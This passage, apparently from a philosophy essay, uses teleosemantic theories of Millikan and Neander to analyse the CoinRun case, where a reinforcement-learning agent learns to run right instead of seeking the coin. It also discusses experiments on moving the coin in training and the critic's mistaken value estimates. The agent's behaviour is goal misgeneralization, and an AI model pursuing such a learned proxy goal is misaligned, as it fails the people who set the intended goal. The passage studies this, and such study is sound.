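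Even complete measurements might not settle the coin case, because teleosemantic theories differ on it. Moving right earned rewards only because it led to the coin, so on a view like Millikan's, the function of the agent's activity was to reach coins, and running past one is a failure. On a view like Neander's, the function of the agent's states depends on what the agent responded to. If it never responded to the coin, its states could not have the function of responding to it, and they are accurate when they steer it to the right. The same dispute arises over the frog and the pellet, but here experimenters can change the agent's history and train it again.

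Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. The difference in reward can be very small. If the coin were moved in 20 of 1,000 levels, an agent that always runs right might still touch it by chance in 11 of those 20. It would then collect 991 coins, against 1,000 for an agent that looks for them. But moving right can't explain success in the other 9 levels. Similarly, adding round, green objects with a target of 1 to the first example would drive the weights towards 1 for shape and 0 for colour. The network would then give 0 for a red square, although none had appeared in training.

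The critic in the original CoinRun agent is easier to judge than the part that chose the moves. Training adjusted the critic's estimates to match the rewards that followed. When the coin was away from the end wall, the critic still gave its highest estimates near the wall, and no reward came. Those estimates were false by the standard of the critic's own training signal, whatever the agent's movements were for. In Millikan's terms, the critic's state was descriptive. The state that sent the agent to the right was closer to directive, and it could succeed in moving the agent to a place with nothing to collect.
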